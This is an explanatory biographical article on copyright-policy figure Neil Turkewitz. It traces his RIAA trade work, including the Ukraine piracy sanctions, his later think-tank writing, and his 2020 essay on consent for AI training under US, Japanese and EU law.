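# Neil Turkewitz: from record-industry trade policy to criticism of AI training

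## Education, RIAA posts and the copyright rules Turkewitz worked with

Neil Turkewitz is a US copyright-policy specialist who spent about three decades at the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA), the trade body of the US record labels, and later became a critic of training artificial intelligence on creative work without the creators' consent. At the RIAA he pressed foreign governments to strengthen their copyright laws and act against piracy, and he advised the US officials who negotiated trade agreements. He left in 2016 and has since worked as a policy counsel, consultant and essayist.

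Piracy and AI training both raise the legal question of when someone may copy a work without asking its owner. A pirate CD plant copies recordings to sell them, while an AI developer copies recordings, books and pictures to train a model. The treaties Turkewitz dealt with at the RIAA limit how far a country may excuse copying without permission, so he already knew much of the relevant law when the dispute over AI began.

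His professional profiles do not list where or what he studied, but he appears on official committee lists with "Esq." after his name, a title US lawyers use.

### Posts at the RIAA

The RIAA's chairman and chief executive, Cary Sherman, announced Turkewitz's departure on May 17, 2016. Sherman (2016), in *A Tribute To RIAA's Neil Turkewitz And An Extraordinary Career*, counted 29 years of service, which would put his arrival in about 1987. Manne (2016), in *Truth on the Market welcomes our newest blogger, Neil Turkewitz*, counted 30, probably because of rounding. By November, Turkewitz was senior policy counsel at the International Center for Law & Economics, a US research organisation.

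He was an executive vice president by February 2001, according to *Statement of Neil Turkewitz, RIAA Executive VP Regarding RIAA Filing to USTR* (2001), a press statement about piracy abroad. By 2004 his title was "Executive Vice President, International", and he still held it when he left the RIAA. Neither Sherman nor Manne gives his earlier posts, so it is unclear how senior he was when governments negotiated the two most important sets of rules in his field, completed in 1994 and 1996.

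### Exclusive rights, exceptions and AI training

Copyright is a set of exclusive rights, each a legal power to permit or forbid a particular use of a work, such as copying it, adapting it or transmitting it to the public. A recorded song usually has two sets of rights, one in the composition and one in the recording. Record labels deal mostly in recording rights, which many countries class as "related rights" and have protected less strongly than the rights of authors. Much of the record industry's work abroad has aimed to close that gap.

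Every copyright system also has exceptions, which allow some uses without permission. Many countries list them by purpose: quotation, for instance, or teaching. US law has such lists too, but adds an open-ended doctrine called fair use, under which a court looks at the particular case and weighs four factors:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
- the nature of the work
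- how much of the work the user took, and how important that part was
- the effect on the market for the work, or on its value

No single factor settles the matter, and a user may learn only after a lawsuit whether a use was fair.

Unlike fair use, which concerns one user's conduct, the three-step test found in several treaties concerns a country's laws. It requires that a copyright exception cover only certain special cases, not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and not unreasonably harm the owner's legitimate interests. An exception that let teachers copy a short extract for a class would have a good chance of passing. One that let anybody copy whole albums would replace ordinary sales, so it would fail the second step even if a legislature had good reasons for enacting it.

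AI training involves copying at several points. A developer gathers works, often by downloading them from the web, and stores them in a dataset. Software converts the text, sound or images into numbers. During training, a computer loads batches of this material into memory, and the model predicts part of it, such as the next fragment of a sentence. The training program then adjusts the model's internal values, called parameters, to reduce the error, and repeats the process over a very large number of examples. The result is a set of parameters rather than a library of files, although models can sometimes reproduce passages or pictures almost exactly.

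Most of the copying therefore happens before any customer uses the model. The legal dispute is partly about whether those early copies need the owner's permission or are covered by an exception. In the United States, developers rely mainly on fair use. Some other countries have written exceptions into law for text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis of large bodies of work.

### TRIPS and the WIPO Internet Treaties

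The Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS) took effect in 1995 as part of the new World Trade Organization (WTO). It requires each member to give authors most of the rights in the Berne Convention, an older copyright treaty, and to let record producers forbid copying of their recordings for at least 50 years. It also applies the three-step test to exceptions to copyright.

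TRIPS required more enforcement than earlier copyright treaties. A member's courts must be able to order infringers to stop and pay damages. Its customs service must have a procedure for holding pirated goods at the border, and its criminal law must punish wilful piracy on a commercial scale. A state that believes another has broken these rules can bring a case at the WTO. If it wins and the other state does not comply, the WTO can authorise it to retaliate, for instance with higher tariffs. Only governments can bring such cases, so a record label with a grievance against a foreign country has to persuade its own government to act. This is why a trade body would keep a specialist like Turkewitz in Washington.

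Negotiators finished TRIPS before the internet had become a mass market for music. In December 1996, members of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, adopted two further agreements, known as the WIPO Internet Treaties. The WIPO Copyright Treaty protects authors, and the WIPO Performances and Phonograms Treaty protects performers and record producers ("phonogram" is the treaty word for a sound recording). Both require states to give owners control over making works available on demand, so putting a song online for others to download needs permission even if nobody downloads it. Both also require legal remedies against people who break digital locks or remove the electronic information that identifies a work and its owner. The treaties bind only the states that join them, and WIPO, unlike the WTO, cannot authorise retaliation.

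### Copyright in free trade agreements

US free trade agreements supplied some of that missing force. Countries that wanted better access to the US market accepted a chapter on intellectual property, which the agreement's dispute procedure covered. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Intellectual Property Rights (IPR) and International Trade* (2015), US negotiators had aimed since TRIPS for protection similar to that in US law and for adherence to the WIPO Internet Treaties. In 2015, the United States had 14 such agreements with 20 countries. Trade lawyers call the agreements' standards "TRIPS-plus" because they go beyond the TRIPS minimum.

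Turkewitz belonged to ITAC-15, the official industry committee that reviewed the US trade agreement with South Korea. The committee reported to the President, Congress and the trade negotiators in *The U.S. – Korea Free Trade Agreement (FTA)* (2007). Korea agreed to protect most works for the author's life plus 70 years. For sound recordings, the industry wanted 95 years from publication, as in US law, but the two governments settled on 70. Korea also accepted rules against breaking digital locks, modelled on a 1998 US statute, and a procedure for copyright owners to have infringing material removed from websites.

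Two clauses in the Korean text bear directly on the later argument about AI. One requires Korea to extend the copyright owner's exclusive right over copying to temporary copies, such as those in a computer's working memory, which Korea had long refused to do. ITAC-15 supported the clause, arguing that people can fully exploit a work over a network without making a permanent copy. Under such a rule, a developer who loads a song into memory for training has copied it, even if no file remains afterwards. The developer can still rely on an exception if one applies.

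The other clause is a footnote that repeats the three-step test and adds that a country may adopt exceptions based on fair use if they pass it. ITAC-15 did not object to the substance, since every US trade agreement already allowed exceptions that met the test, but it thought naming particular kinds of exception was unhelpful and superfluous. The report gives the collective position of the committee, on which Turkewitz represented the record labels, that exceptions are permissible within the limits of the three-step test. It does not isolate his own opinion.

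### The advisory committee on intellectual property

ITAC-15 (Industry Trade Advisory Committee 15) covered intellectual property rights. It was part of a system Congress set up in 1974 to bring private-sector advice into trade policy. Simmons (2014), in *Other-Than-Industry Representation on Industry Trade Advisory Committees*, described three tiers: a presidential committee of up to 45 people for trade policy as a whole, committees below it for broad subjects such as labour or the environment, and, at the bottom, 22 technical committees for particular sectors, 16 of them for industry. The Secretary of Commerce and the US Trade Representative appoint the industry members, who must represent a US company or association with a stake in international trade.

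As "cleared advisors", members can read draft treaty text during negotiations, which the public cannot, and can tell US negotiators which clauses to seek or resist. When the talks end, the committee has to report on whether the agreement is fair to its sector. For the Korean agreement, ITAC-15 worked from a draft on a secure government website and complained that it had to report before lawyers had settled the final wording.

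The committee still exists, now as ITAC 14. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Charter of the Industry Trade Advisory Committee on Intellectual Property Rights* (2026) limits it to advising on trade barriers, negotiations and the implementation of existing agreements. Its influence comes from early access and the technical detail its members can supply.

Critics objected to who had that access. Scherer (2004) reported in *USTR's Advisory Committee on Intellectual Property Rights* that Turkewitz was one of 15 committee members, none of whom represented a non-commercial interest. James Love of the Consumer Project on Technology told Scherer that the committee was lopsided even as an industry body because it had no generic drug makers, internet service providers or companies such as IBM and Google. The Commerce Department replied that the law permits committees of only industry representatives,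 and that its requirement of "fair balance" means balance among industry views.

The membership did broaden. IBM and Cisco had seats by 2007, and *ITAC Members and Representatives On Intellectual Property Rights*, an official list archived in 2008, includes a lawyer for the Global Health Council, a public-health group. By early 2012 the health representative had left, and Verizon, AT&T and the generic drug maker Mylan were members, according to a list published that year by KEI, an advocacy group critical of secrecy in trade talks. Another campaign group, Public Knowledge, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation told Congress that the committee "overwhelmingly represents the interests of IP owners".

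Manne described Turkewitz as the committee's vice-chairman, and Turkewitz's later profile at the International Center for Law & Economics gives him the same title. He appears as an ordinary member in 2004, 2007, 2008 and early 2012, each time with other people as vice-chairmen. He most likely held the post between 2012 and his departure from the RIAA in 2016, though he could also have held it between 2008 and 2012.

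He also sat on the board of the Global Intellectual Property Center, which campaigned for stronger intellectual property protection. The centre was part of the US Chamber of Commerce, a private business lobby.

### Claims about his part in the treaties

Sherman's farewell said Turkewitz had "spearheaded" major international initiatives for the RIAA, including TRIPS, the WIPO Internet Treaties and the free trade agreements of the previous 15 years. Manne went further, calling him "instrumental" in the negotiation of TRIPS and crediting him with coordinating a worldwide effort that led to the WIPO treaties. *Neil Turkewitz*, an undated later profile from the International Center for Law & Economics, is milder and mentions only his "participation in negotiations surrounding" TRIPS.

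All three accounts come from organisations that employed him or were about to publish him, and none names a clause, draft or meeting that would let a reader check his contribution. By 2016 Sherman had worked with him for "almost two decades". Governments had already concluded both TRIPS and the WIPO treaties when that period began, in about 1997, so Sherman may have known of Turkewitz's part in them mainly secondhand. Sherman's phrase "on behalf of RIAA" also fits well with the possibility that Turkewitz led the trade body's campaign for a treaty without having much effect on what governments finally signed.

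The evidence is firmer for the free trade agreements. Turkewitz sat for years on ITAC-15, the committee whose members could read the drafts, and its report on Korea details what it asked for. But he was one of 19 members in 2007, and the committee did not get what it wanted on some of the points that mattered most to record labels. Besides the shorter term for recordings, the Korean agreement let each country deny the other's record producers and performers equal treatment in traditional broadcasting. ITAC-15 called this result "highly objectionable".

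## Using US trade pressure against music piracy, 1998 to 2015

The RIAA's main tool against piracy abroad was Special 301, part of the US Trade Act of 1974. It requires the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR) to name each year the countries that protect US intellectual property poorly or deny its owners fair access to their markets. The United States can then penalise a country's exports, including goods unrelated to music. Turkewitz spoke publicly for the RIAA on these cases from at least 1998 until 2015.

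### How a Special 301 case works

The RIAA filed its complaints through the International Intellectual Property Alliance (IIPA), a coalition of trade bodies for music, film, publishing and software. It had seven member associations, representing more than 1,450 companies, according to IIPA (2000). A case could go through these steps:

1. In February, IIPA sends USTR a report on dozens of countries. It estimates losses, describes faults in each country's laws and policing, and recommends how USTR should rank the country.
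2. USTR reviews the evidence with other government agencies and publishes its decisions, usually in the spring. It can place a country on the Watch List or the more serious Priority Watch List. Neither carries a penalty in itself.
3. USTR can designate the worst offenders as Priority Foreign Countries. It may then open an investigation within 30 days, according to a text published by the American Institute in Taiwan, and it seeks talks with the government concerned.
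4. If USTR finds that the country's conduct is unreasonable and burdens US commerce, it can withdraw trade benefits or impose higher duties.
5. USTR can end these measures when it no longer considers them appropriate. They also lapse after four years unless the affected US industry asks in writing to continue them.

One benefit at risk is the Generalized System of Preferences (GSP), which lets developing countries export many products to the United States duty-free. More than 140 economies took part in 2004, according to RIAA (2004). Countries must adequately protect intellectual property to be eligible, so an industry can petition for a country's removal without waiting for a Special 301 designation.

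### Bulgaria in 1998

The threat of penalties was sometimes enough. In February 1998 the RIAA asked USTR to designate Bulgaria a Priority Foreign Country, according to Stereophile's *RIAA Files Report Outlines Copyright and Market-Access Problems in 55 Countries*. The RIAA blamed five CD plants for most of the piracy and estimated that US record companies lost $125 million in 1997. The plants could make more than 60 million discs a year, while Bulgarians bought fewer than one million.

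Turkewitz said the industry's filings had begun to focus less on copyright reform and more on enforcement. He argued that nearly every country now had basic copyright principles but that many were not applying them.

Stefan Krawczyk of the International Federation of the Phonographic Industry (IFPI), the record industry's international body, told the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL that Bulgaria had come "very, very close" to sanctions before its government cracked down on piracy (Synovitz, 2002). Bulgaria introduced controls on its plants in 1998, but large-scale pirate production soon appeared in Ukraine.

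### The case against Ukraine

Ukraine had at least five plants producing mostly pirate discs, according to IIPA's *2001 Special 301 Report*. They could make 70 million discs a year, while the legitimate home market was no more than five million. Most of the output went abroad. The plants were private companies, but Krawczyk said they rented their premises from the Ukrainian military.

Ukrainian law was part of the problem. It gave foreign sound recordings no protection until February 2000, and even then it did not cover recordings released before that date. A plant could therefore press an old American album without infringing the record company's rights under Ukrainian law. In a 1992 trade agreement with the United States, Ukraine had promised modern copyright laws by the end of 1993.

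IIPA petitioned for Ukraine's removal from GSP in June 1999. On June 5, 2000, Presidents Bill Clinton and Leonid Kuchma announced a joint action plan, under which Ukraine would:

- close the plants and seize illegal material, allowing them to reopen only under a licensing system
- require codes on discs to identify where they were made, and monitor equipment, raw materials and exports
- reform its copyright law and introduce effective penalties

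IIPA announced the next day that Ukraine had suspended production at all five plants. It credited the recording industry in particular with helping with the plan, but did not mention Turkewitz. The November 1 deadline passed without the promised reforms, and by February 2001 IIPA reported that illegal production continued unabated.

In his statement on that month's filing, Turkewitz predicted that USTR would designate Ukraine, and that Ukraine would lose its GSP benefits and face sanctions unless it radically changed course. USTR designated Ukraine on March 12 and opened an investigation. USTR said that Ukraine had met none of its commitments under the plan, and it relied on the record industry's estimates of production and losses.

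IIPA (2001) then asked for an immediate end to Ukraine's GSP benefits and for additional sanctions equal to the industries' losses. Its counsel, Eric Schwartz, wrote that IIPA and its members "do not wish to penalize Ukraine at all" but saw no other viable option.

USTR suspended Ukraine's GSP benefits on August 24, 2001. On December 11 it decided to add 100% duties on Ukrainian goods worth about $75 million a year, but delayed them because parliament was about to vote on a law to license disc plants. Parliament rejected the law on December 20, and USTR announced the duties the same day. They took effect on January 23, 2002, according to the official notice reproduced in McCullagh's *U.S. says Ukraine turns blind eye to piracy, levies tariffs* (2002). The goods included fuel oil, fertiliser, shoes, diamonds, copper and aluminium. Steel does not appear in the notice, although several news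 outlets reported that it was included.

Parliament passed a weaker law on January 17. RFE/RL reported that it let manufacturers make discs before applying for a licence. According to *U.S. Punishes Ukraine for Piracy* (2002), a news report from Kyiv, parliament had rejected a version that would have let prosecutors enter plants at any time, with or without a warrant.

USTR lifted the duties on August 30, 2005, after Ukraine strengthened its disc law, according to its *Modification of Action Under Section 301(b)* (2005). US copyright industries asked USTR to keep GSP benefits suspended until enforcement improved too. USTR restored the benefits on January 23, 2006, and moved Ukraine down to the Priority Watch List. The duties lasted about three years and seven months, and the GSP suspension almost four and a half years.

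### What happened to the plants

Two Ukrainian disc plants suspended operations in 2002 and moved their production lines to Belarus, Russia and Bulgaria, according to IIPA's *2004 Special 301 Report* (2004). Most of the relocated operations resumed pirate production and continued to supply Ukraine through their old distributors. One line later came back from Bulgaria. By early 2004 four plants were operating in Ukraine at limited capacity, and the industry estimated that they could make about 30 million discs a year.

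Capacity then rose again. Two new plants opened in 2005, and IIPA's *2006 Special 301 Report* (2006) put total national capacity at about 90 million discs. Two plants that the record industry had accused of large-scale illegal production were still in full operation. Officials had fined one of them, but a court in Kyiv overturned the fine.

Even so, USTR's *Results of Out-Of-Cycle Review Under Section 182 and Termination of Action* (2006) concluded that Ukraine was "no longer a major producer" of pirate discs sold elsewhere in Europe, though they still passed through the country. The two accounts are compatible, because a plant's capacity does not show how many pirate discs it makes, and IIPA agreed that production had slowed for most of its industries.

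US pressure probably contributed to that decline. Krawczyk said in January 2002 that international attention had already led Ukrainian producers to keep a lower profile. But he also said Russian producers had taken over Ukraine's role, so the fall in Ukrainian exports overstates the reduction in piracy across the region. The duties are harder to credit for the 2005 law, which came more than three years after they began, under a new president, Viktor Yushchenko.

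### The exchange with John Gilmore

The sanctions started an argument on Politech, a mailing list run by the journalist Declan McCullagh. John Gilmore, co-founder of the digital-rights group the Electronic Frontier Foundation, praised Ukraine for rejecting the licensing law. In a post McCullagh published as *John Gilmore on Ukraine doing the right thing, fighting RIAA* (2002), Gilmore compared CD-making equipment to printing presses and blank discs to paper. He argued that surprise inspections of printers, compulsory identifying marks and controls on the paper trade would be censorship, and that the United States was trying to impose their equivalent on Ukraine.

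Turkewitz's reply appeared later the same day in McCullagh's *RIAA replies to John Gilmore on Ukraine* (2002). It came from the email address of an RIAA colleague, Jano Cabrera, who told McCullagh that Turkewitz had written it.

Turkewitz argued that the vote was only the final trigger, and that the United States had imposed sanctions because Ukraine had violated "nearly every provision" of the June 2000 agreement. He was right that the dispute was broader than the vote, since Ukraine had missed its deadline by more than a year and had lost its GSP benefits four months before the vote. But he played down the law's importance. USTR had postponed the duties to see whether the law would pass. Robert Zoellick, the US Trade Representative, cited the failure to pass adequate legislation by the end of 2001 as the reason for acting, according to Pinsent Masons' *Sanctions imposed against Ukraine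 over piracy*. A US embassy spokeswoman also told Synovitz that Washington would lift the sanctions once Ukraine passed a strong law, even before it took effect.

He also wrote that Congress had directed the administration to impose such sanctions. But USTR acted under a provision that let it judge what response was appropriate, and it had postponed decisions on Ukraine several times.

Turkewitz said the rule on codes was "entirely content neutral" because it applied to every disc, whatever was on it. A plant making pirate copies would not want to put its name on them, so the codes would deter piracy at the source. He thought this would require less surveillance and intrusion into private spaces than pursuing discs after they left the factory.

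In McCullagh's *Ukraine parliament snubs U.S.; more debate with Esther Dyson* (2002), Seth Schoen, another contributor, replied that Gilmore was defending anonymous publishing and did not oppose copyright enforcement in general. Content neutrality does not fully address that concern, because a rule that applies regardless of a disc's contents can still make the disc easier to trace. The risk was limited, because the code identified the factory and an investigator would still need the factory's records to find the customer.

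Turkewitz had a good case for the codes, because Ukraine's plants could make at least 14 times as many discs as its legitimate market needed. His claim about intrusion is weaker for the whole programme, which might have spared shoppers and street traders but put the plants under close supervision. The version parliament rejected reportedly allowed searches without a warrant, and in 2006 IIPA was asking for monthly surprise inspections and round-the-clock security at the plants.

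The two sides also disagreed about why parliament had voted no. Turkewitz blamed the influence of pirates but offered no evidence. Alexander Moskalyuk, another contributor, pointed to hostility between parliament and the president, with elections due in March. The technology writer Esther Dyson wrote in McCullagh's *Esther Dyson replies to RIAA, says CD copyright laws necessary* (2002) that Turkewitz was right "in many respects". She argued that weak copyright enforcement hurt Ukraine's own software developers.

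### The dispute over loss figures

The industry's loss estimates affected both the case for sanctions and their size, but the estimates were inconsistent. In February 2001 IIPA put the music industry's annual losses from Ukrainian piracy at $210 million. Two months later it gave an RIAA estimate of $160 million, defined as money that would otherwise have returned to the US economy. In January 2002 IFPI estimated the international industry's losses at $180 million to $250 million. The figures may differ partly because they measured different things.

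The main difficulty is working out how many buyers of pirate discs would otherwise have bought legal ones. In Kyiv, according to RFE/RL (2002), a pirate CD cost about $2 and a legal one about $16, a difference of about half the average monthly salary. Few Ukrainians could have afforded the legal version. Krawczyk answered that the estimated losses came from exports, including to the European Union and North America, where more buyers could have paid full price.

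The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal policy for Congress, examined this kind of estimate in *Intellectual Property* (2010). GAO explained that counting each fake as one lost sale requires that the fake be almost identical in quality, that the buyer pay full price, and that the buyer not know it is a fake. Many of the experts it interviewed thought fakes were unlikely to replace genuine sales one for one when the fakes were much cheaper. GAO also found that industry associations did not always disclose their data and methods, which made their estimates hard to verify.

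GAO still found that research on particular industries suggested piracy was "sizeable", and that record companies had lost sales on a wide scale to online piracy. IIPA had also been at least partly open about how it reached its figures, since it attached a description of its members' methods to its 2001 testimony on Ukraine.

The music, film and business software industries together claimed about $217 million in losses, and IIPA wanted sanctions to match. USTR chose goods worth $75 million, about a third as much, so it evidently did not use the industries' figures to set the sanctions. It said the amount reflected the burden on US commerce, but its notice gave no calculation.

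### The dispute over national choice

Critics also objected that trade pressure overrode decisions that belonged to other countries. Piotr Mitros, a contributor to the Politech debate, said he would support sanctions against massive piracy, but that expecting a country to enforce basic copyright law was different from dictating how it should do so. Kuchma complained that Washington wanted a stricter law than any other country had. Mykhailo Pavlovsky, a co-sponsor of the weaker law, said it defended Ukraine's interests and protected its young CD industry from destruction.

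The cost also fell largely on people who had nothing to do with piracy, such as shoe and fertiliser makers. The Ukrainian government expected to lose as much as $470 million a year, far more than the $75 million in trade that USTR had targeted. Ukraine could not challenge the duties at the WTO because it was not a member.

The industry's strongest reply was that Ukraine had agreed to these obligations. Ukraine had received normal trading terms under the 1992 agreement in return for promises that included copyright protection, and the 2000 plan specifically called for codes on discs and controls on the plants that made them. Turkewitz also argued that enforcement would help the countries concerned. "It is not only US works that are affected by piracy," he said in RIAA (2002), adding that a little culture perished every day that governments failed to protect creators.

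These replies justify pressing Ukraine to stop the exports, which harmed people in other countries. They are less persuasive on the details of the licensing law. Kuchma had agreed to the plan, but parliament had to enact it, and US pressure left legislators little room to control the plants differently.

### GSP reviews in 2004

The RIAA continued to use GSP against other countries. On July 2, 2004, USTR announced decisions on petitions from the US copyright industries. USTR continued its investigation of Russia, extended the one on Brazil by 90 days and opened one on Pakistan, but removed none of the three countries from the programme.

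Turkewitz wanted USTR to act faster. He said it would have been "more appropriate" to end Russia's and Brazil's benefits at once and restore them if the countries improved. USTR preferred to keep the benefits as leverage while talks continued. Turkewitz welcomed the Pakistan investigation, saying that producers there had made an estimated 180 million pirate discs in 2003 and exported most of them to 46 countries.

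### From disc plants to vKontakte

By the 2010s the industry's main concern was online piracy. In a statement published by RIAA (2013), Turkewitz said the Russian recorded-music market had shrunk by 30% in 2011 to $76 million, making it smaller than Poland's. He attributed much of this to vKontakte, a Russian social network that USTR had identified as a leading pirate marketplace, and argued that licensed services could not compete fairly with it. He did not show how much of the shortfall vKontakte had caused.

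For China, Turkewitz made a clearer comparison, with Thailand. Music revenue per person in China was a tenth of Thailand's, although the two countries had similar incomes, and he concluded that China's market should be worth at least $1 billion instead of $82.8 million. This comparison avoids guessing how many pirate copies replaced a sale, but it does not separate the effects of piracy from those of Chinese regulation, which he also blamed.

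The same statement included a request for USTR to designate Ukraine a Priority Foreign Country again and withdraw its GSP benefits, which had been restored seven years earlier. In April 2015, RIAA published Turkewitz's response to that year's Special 301 report. He noted that USTR had listed vKontakte among the world's "notorious markets" for five years running (RIAA 2015).

By February 2015, Turkewitz's priorities had changed with the music business. In RIAA's *Coalition of Copyright Industries Highlights Major Impediments to Foreign Markets* (2015), he said the industry no longer depended only on "selling objects" and that licensing had become a core part of its income. He wanted stronger legal tools against unlicensed platforms and more accountability from internet companies. He also urged Russia, Ukraine, Mexico and the United Arab Emirates to let collecting societies, which license recordings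 on behalf of music owners, collect payment fairly.

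## Independent work after 2016 and the first AI essay

In November 2016, six months after the RIAA announced his departure, Turkewitz joined the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) as senior policy counsel. He kept writing about the legal duties of internet companies, the subject of his last RIAA campaigns. He also ran a consultancy and joined a musicians' organisation. Around early 2020, he published an essay arguing that AI developers should seek consent before using copyrighted work.

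### ICLE and its blog

ICLE is a non-profit research centre in Portland, Oregon, that applies economics to law and regulation. Its founder, Geoffrey Manne, had taught law and worked in Microsoft's legal department. According to InfluenceWatch, an online guide to advocacy groups, ICLE takes money from individuals, foundations and businesses but does not disclose its donors.

Some of them appear in tax filings. The Charles Koch Institute gave $592,000 in 2021, and the Sarah Scaife Foundation gave $125,000 in 2022. The Computer and Communications Industry Association gave $100,000 in 2022, and Gizmodo's *Here's Who Funds the Tech Think Tanks* lists Amazon, Facebook and Google among that association's paying members. These gifts do not show who funded ICLE when Turkewitz arrived, but *Google Academics Inc*, a campaign group's report, describes an earlier link to Google. It lists an antitrust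 paper co-written by Manne among Google-funded studies.

Turkewitz criticised Google on ICLE's blog, Truth on the Market, despite any such funding. The blog lists seven posts by him, dated from November 2016 to July 2017. Besides internet companies, he wrote about what it means to own digital goods and about a South African judgment on copyright and the public interest. In 2026 ICLE listed him as a policy advisor and former senior counsel, without saying when he left the senior counsel post.

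### Platforms and digital locks

His first post criticised a policy paper from the Internet Association, a trade group whose members included Google, Facebook, Amazon and eBay. The association wanted the incoming Trump administration to keep the safe harbours in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. These protect a website from damages for its users' copyright infringement if it meets conditions such as removing infringing material when the copyright owner complains.

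Turkewitz (2016), in *The Internet Association's vision for the future*, pointed out that the same paper called for reform of a 30-year-old privacy law because it was out of date. He thought a copyright law from the dial-up era deserved the same scrutiny. The paper was inconsistent on this point, although a law's age does not show that it works badly. He was wrong that the safe harbours predated all of the association's principal members, since Amazon and eBay both opened in 1995. He asked for a "well-articulated theory of accountability" but did not propose a particular rule.

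A later lawsuit illustrates the problem he had in mind. *Copyright Notebook* (2020), from CPIP, a research centre at George Mason University, describes the composer Maria Schneider's claim against YouTube. She alleged that YouTube gave large copyright owners a tool that finds copies automatically, while smaller owners had to search the site themselves and report each copy separately.

In May 2017 he turned to digital locks. The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, was considering Encrypted Media Extensions, a way for browsers to play encrypted video without a plug-in. The law professor Tim Wu feared that companies would use the encryption to suppress competition, so he asked the consortium to protect people with legitimate reasons to bypass it. Manne and Turkewitz (2017) replied in *Are rules incompatible with the web?* that the standard was optional, worked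 with any supplier's locks and was already in the major browsers.

That addresses the fear that one supplier might control online video, but it does little to address Wu's request for protection. Wu worried about laws that penalise breaking a lock, sometimes for an otherwise lawful purpose. Manne and Turkewitz set those laws aside because the consortium was not debating them. They accused Wu of letting a possible risk outweigh the known harm of unauthorised use.

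### The Equustek ruling

Two of the seven posts concerned *Google v. Equustek*, a Canadian case about whether a court could order Google to change its search results worldwide. Equustek, a Vancouver maker of industrial equipment, accused a company called Datalink of selling products based on trade secrets stolen from Equustek. Datalink ignored court orders, left British Columbia and continued to sell online. A court then ordered Google to remove Datalink's websites from its results worldwide, although Equustek had not accused Google of wrongdoing.

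The Supreme Court of Canada upheld the order in June 2017 by seven votes to two. According to Geist (2017), in *Global Internet Takedown Orders Come to Canada*, the dissenting judges thought that the order was ineffective, that it was in effect permanent though supposedly temporary, and that there were alternatives.

Human Rights Watch warned that other countries would follow Canada's example and force Google to become "the world's censor". Ariel Rabkin of the American Enterprise Institute noted that a Turkish court had already ordered Twitter to remove a US-based critic of Turkey's president. He asked why Turkey should not regulate search results in Canada if Canada could regulate them in Turkey.

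In *Why the Canadian Supreme Court’s Equustek decision is a good thing*, Turkewitz (2017) answered that these critics had looked at the result and ignored the reasoning. The court had applied comity, the principle that courts should respect the laws and interests of other countries. It found no sign that the order would offend any nation's core values, and Google had acknowledged that most countries would probably treat selling pirated products as a legal wrong. An order to silence a political critic would fail that test. Turkewitz added that repressive governments would censor the internet whatever Canada did.

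He was right that the judgment did not support unlimited worldwide orders. But the test gives limited protection in practice, because the court issuing an order also decides whether it would offend other countries. Whether there was any conflict was soon disputed too. In November 2017 a US district court blocked enforcement of the order in the United States, as OpenMedia's *U.S. District Court defends online free expression* (2017) reported. A British Columbia court kept the order in place the following year, finding that the American ruling did not show that Google would break US law by obeying the order.

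In the dispute over Ukraine's disc plants, critics had accused Turkewitz's side of overriding another country's choices. Here he defended a country's power to enforce its own laws against a global company. He favoured stronger intellectual property protection in both cases, but the argument from sovereignty was new, and he used it again when he wrote about AI.

### The consultancy and the Artist Rights Alliance

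Turkewitz is president of Turkewitz Consulting Group. The firm probably advises on copyright policy, since both his International Center for Law & Economics profile and the biography attached to his AI essay describe that as his field. Neither gives the firm's founding date, names a client or lists its services.

Both also call him a member of the Artist Rights Alliance (ARA), a non-profit run by musicians. According to MusicRow's *Jason Isbell, Emmylou Harris, Sheryl Crow Join New Artist Rights Alliance*, ARA had campaigned for the Music Modernization Act, a 2018 US law on music licensing. It relaunched in summer 2020 with an advisory council of well-known musicians. In 2022 it joined the Copyright Alliance, a coalition that represents creators and companies across the creative industries (Copyright Alliance, 2022).

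ARA is small, with revenue of $90,000 in 2022, $70,000 in 2023 and $161,735 in 2024, according to Grantable's *Artist Rights Alliance*, a summary of its tax filings. Intellispect's *Artist Rights Alliance*, which covers a year with the same $90,000 revenue, shows that all of it came from contributions and none from membership dues. Neither summary lists the donors. The 2024 filing does not list Turkewitz as a director.

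Its programme resembles his later writing. The first principle in its Artists' Bill of Rights is an artist's right to control their work. In July 2020 its members told the national campaign committees of both main US parties that using songs for political purposes without the artists' consent breached their rights. Campaigns often rely on general licences that cover the songs, so the complaint was about choice as well as payment. Turkewitz treats consent to AI training in much the same way.

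### "An Exceptional Tale"

Turkewitz published "Copyright and Artificial Intelligence: An Exceptional Tale" on the blogging site Medium. Copyright Clearance Center, which sells copying licences on behalf of publishers, reprinted it as *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence*. The reprint is undated, but in it Turkewitz refers to a recent New York Times story about the facial recognition company Clearview AI. That story appeared on January 18, 2020, so the essay most likely dates from the first months of that year, more than two years before ChatGPT. Turkewitz had already written about related questions, and he mentions his earlier pieces on EU law and fair use.

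The US Copyright Office was then examining AI, and Turkewitz advised it against treating the subject as a race that left no time for "core values". He doubted that the United States needed to change its law on text and data mining, but he wanted it to expand the role of consent in building databases and to reject the idea that fair use covers all copying for this purpose.

### The rules in Japan and the European Union

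He began with foreign law. He wrote that every country that had legislated on the question had accepted that copyright applied and had limited its exceptions "with an eye towards facilitating licensing". His main examples were Japan and the European Union.

Japan's 2018 amendments, in force since January 2019, contain two relevant exceptions. Article 30-4 covers uses that are not meant to let anyone enjoy the thoughts or feelings expressed in a work, and it gives data analysis as an example. It usually covers copying novels to train a model, because the developer is analysing the novels and not offering them to readers. Article 47-5 covers services such as search engines, which process many works and may show users small extracts with the results.

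Turkewitz listed four features of the Japanese rules "as I understand them". He appears to have run the two articles together.

| Turkewitz's account | Article 30-4 (most training) | Article 47-5 (search and similar services) |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning involves copyright | Yes, since the article is an exception to copyright | Yes, for the same reason |
| Only lawfully acquired works qualify | No such condition | Covers works already made public, but not if the user knows that making them public was an infringement |
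| The use of each work must be "minor" | No; allows whatever use is necessary for the purpose | Yes, for material shown with the results |
| Users must honour licence terms | No such condition | No such condition |

A contract may still bind a developer who has accepted its terms, but neither article makes compliance a condition of the exception.

Both articles exclude uses that would unreasonably harm the copyright owner, which is the last part of the three-step test. *General Understanding on AI and Copyright in Japan* (2024), from Japan's Agency for Cultural Affairs, gives as one example a database that the owner sells for data analysis, which a developer could not simply copy for training. An owner's objection alone does not take a work outside Article 30-4. The agency also warned developers against knowingly collecting material from pirate sites, because doing so could increase their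 risk of liability if their models later produced infringing work.

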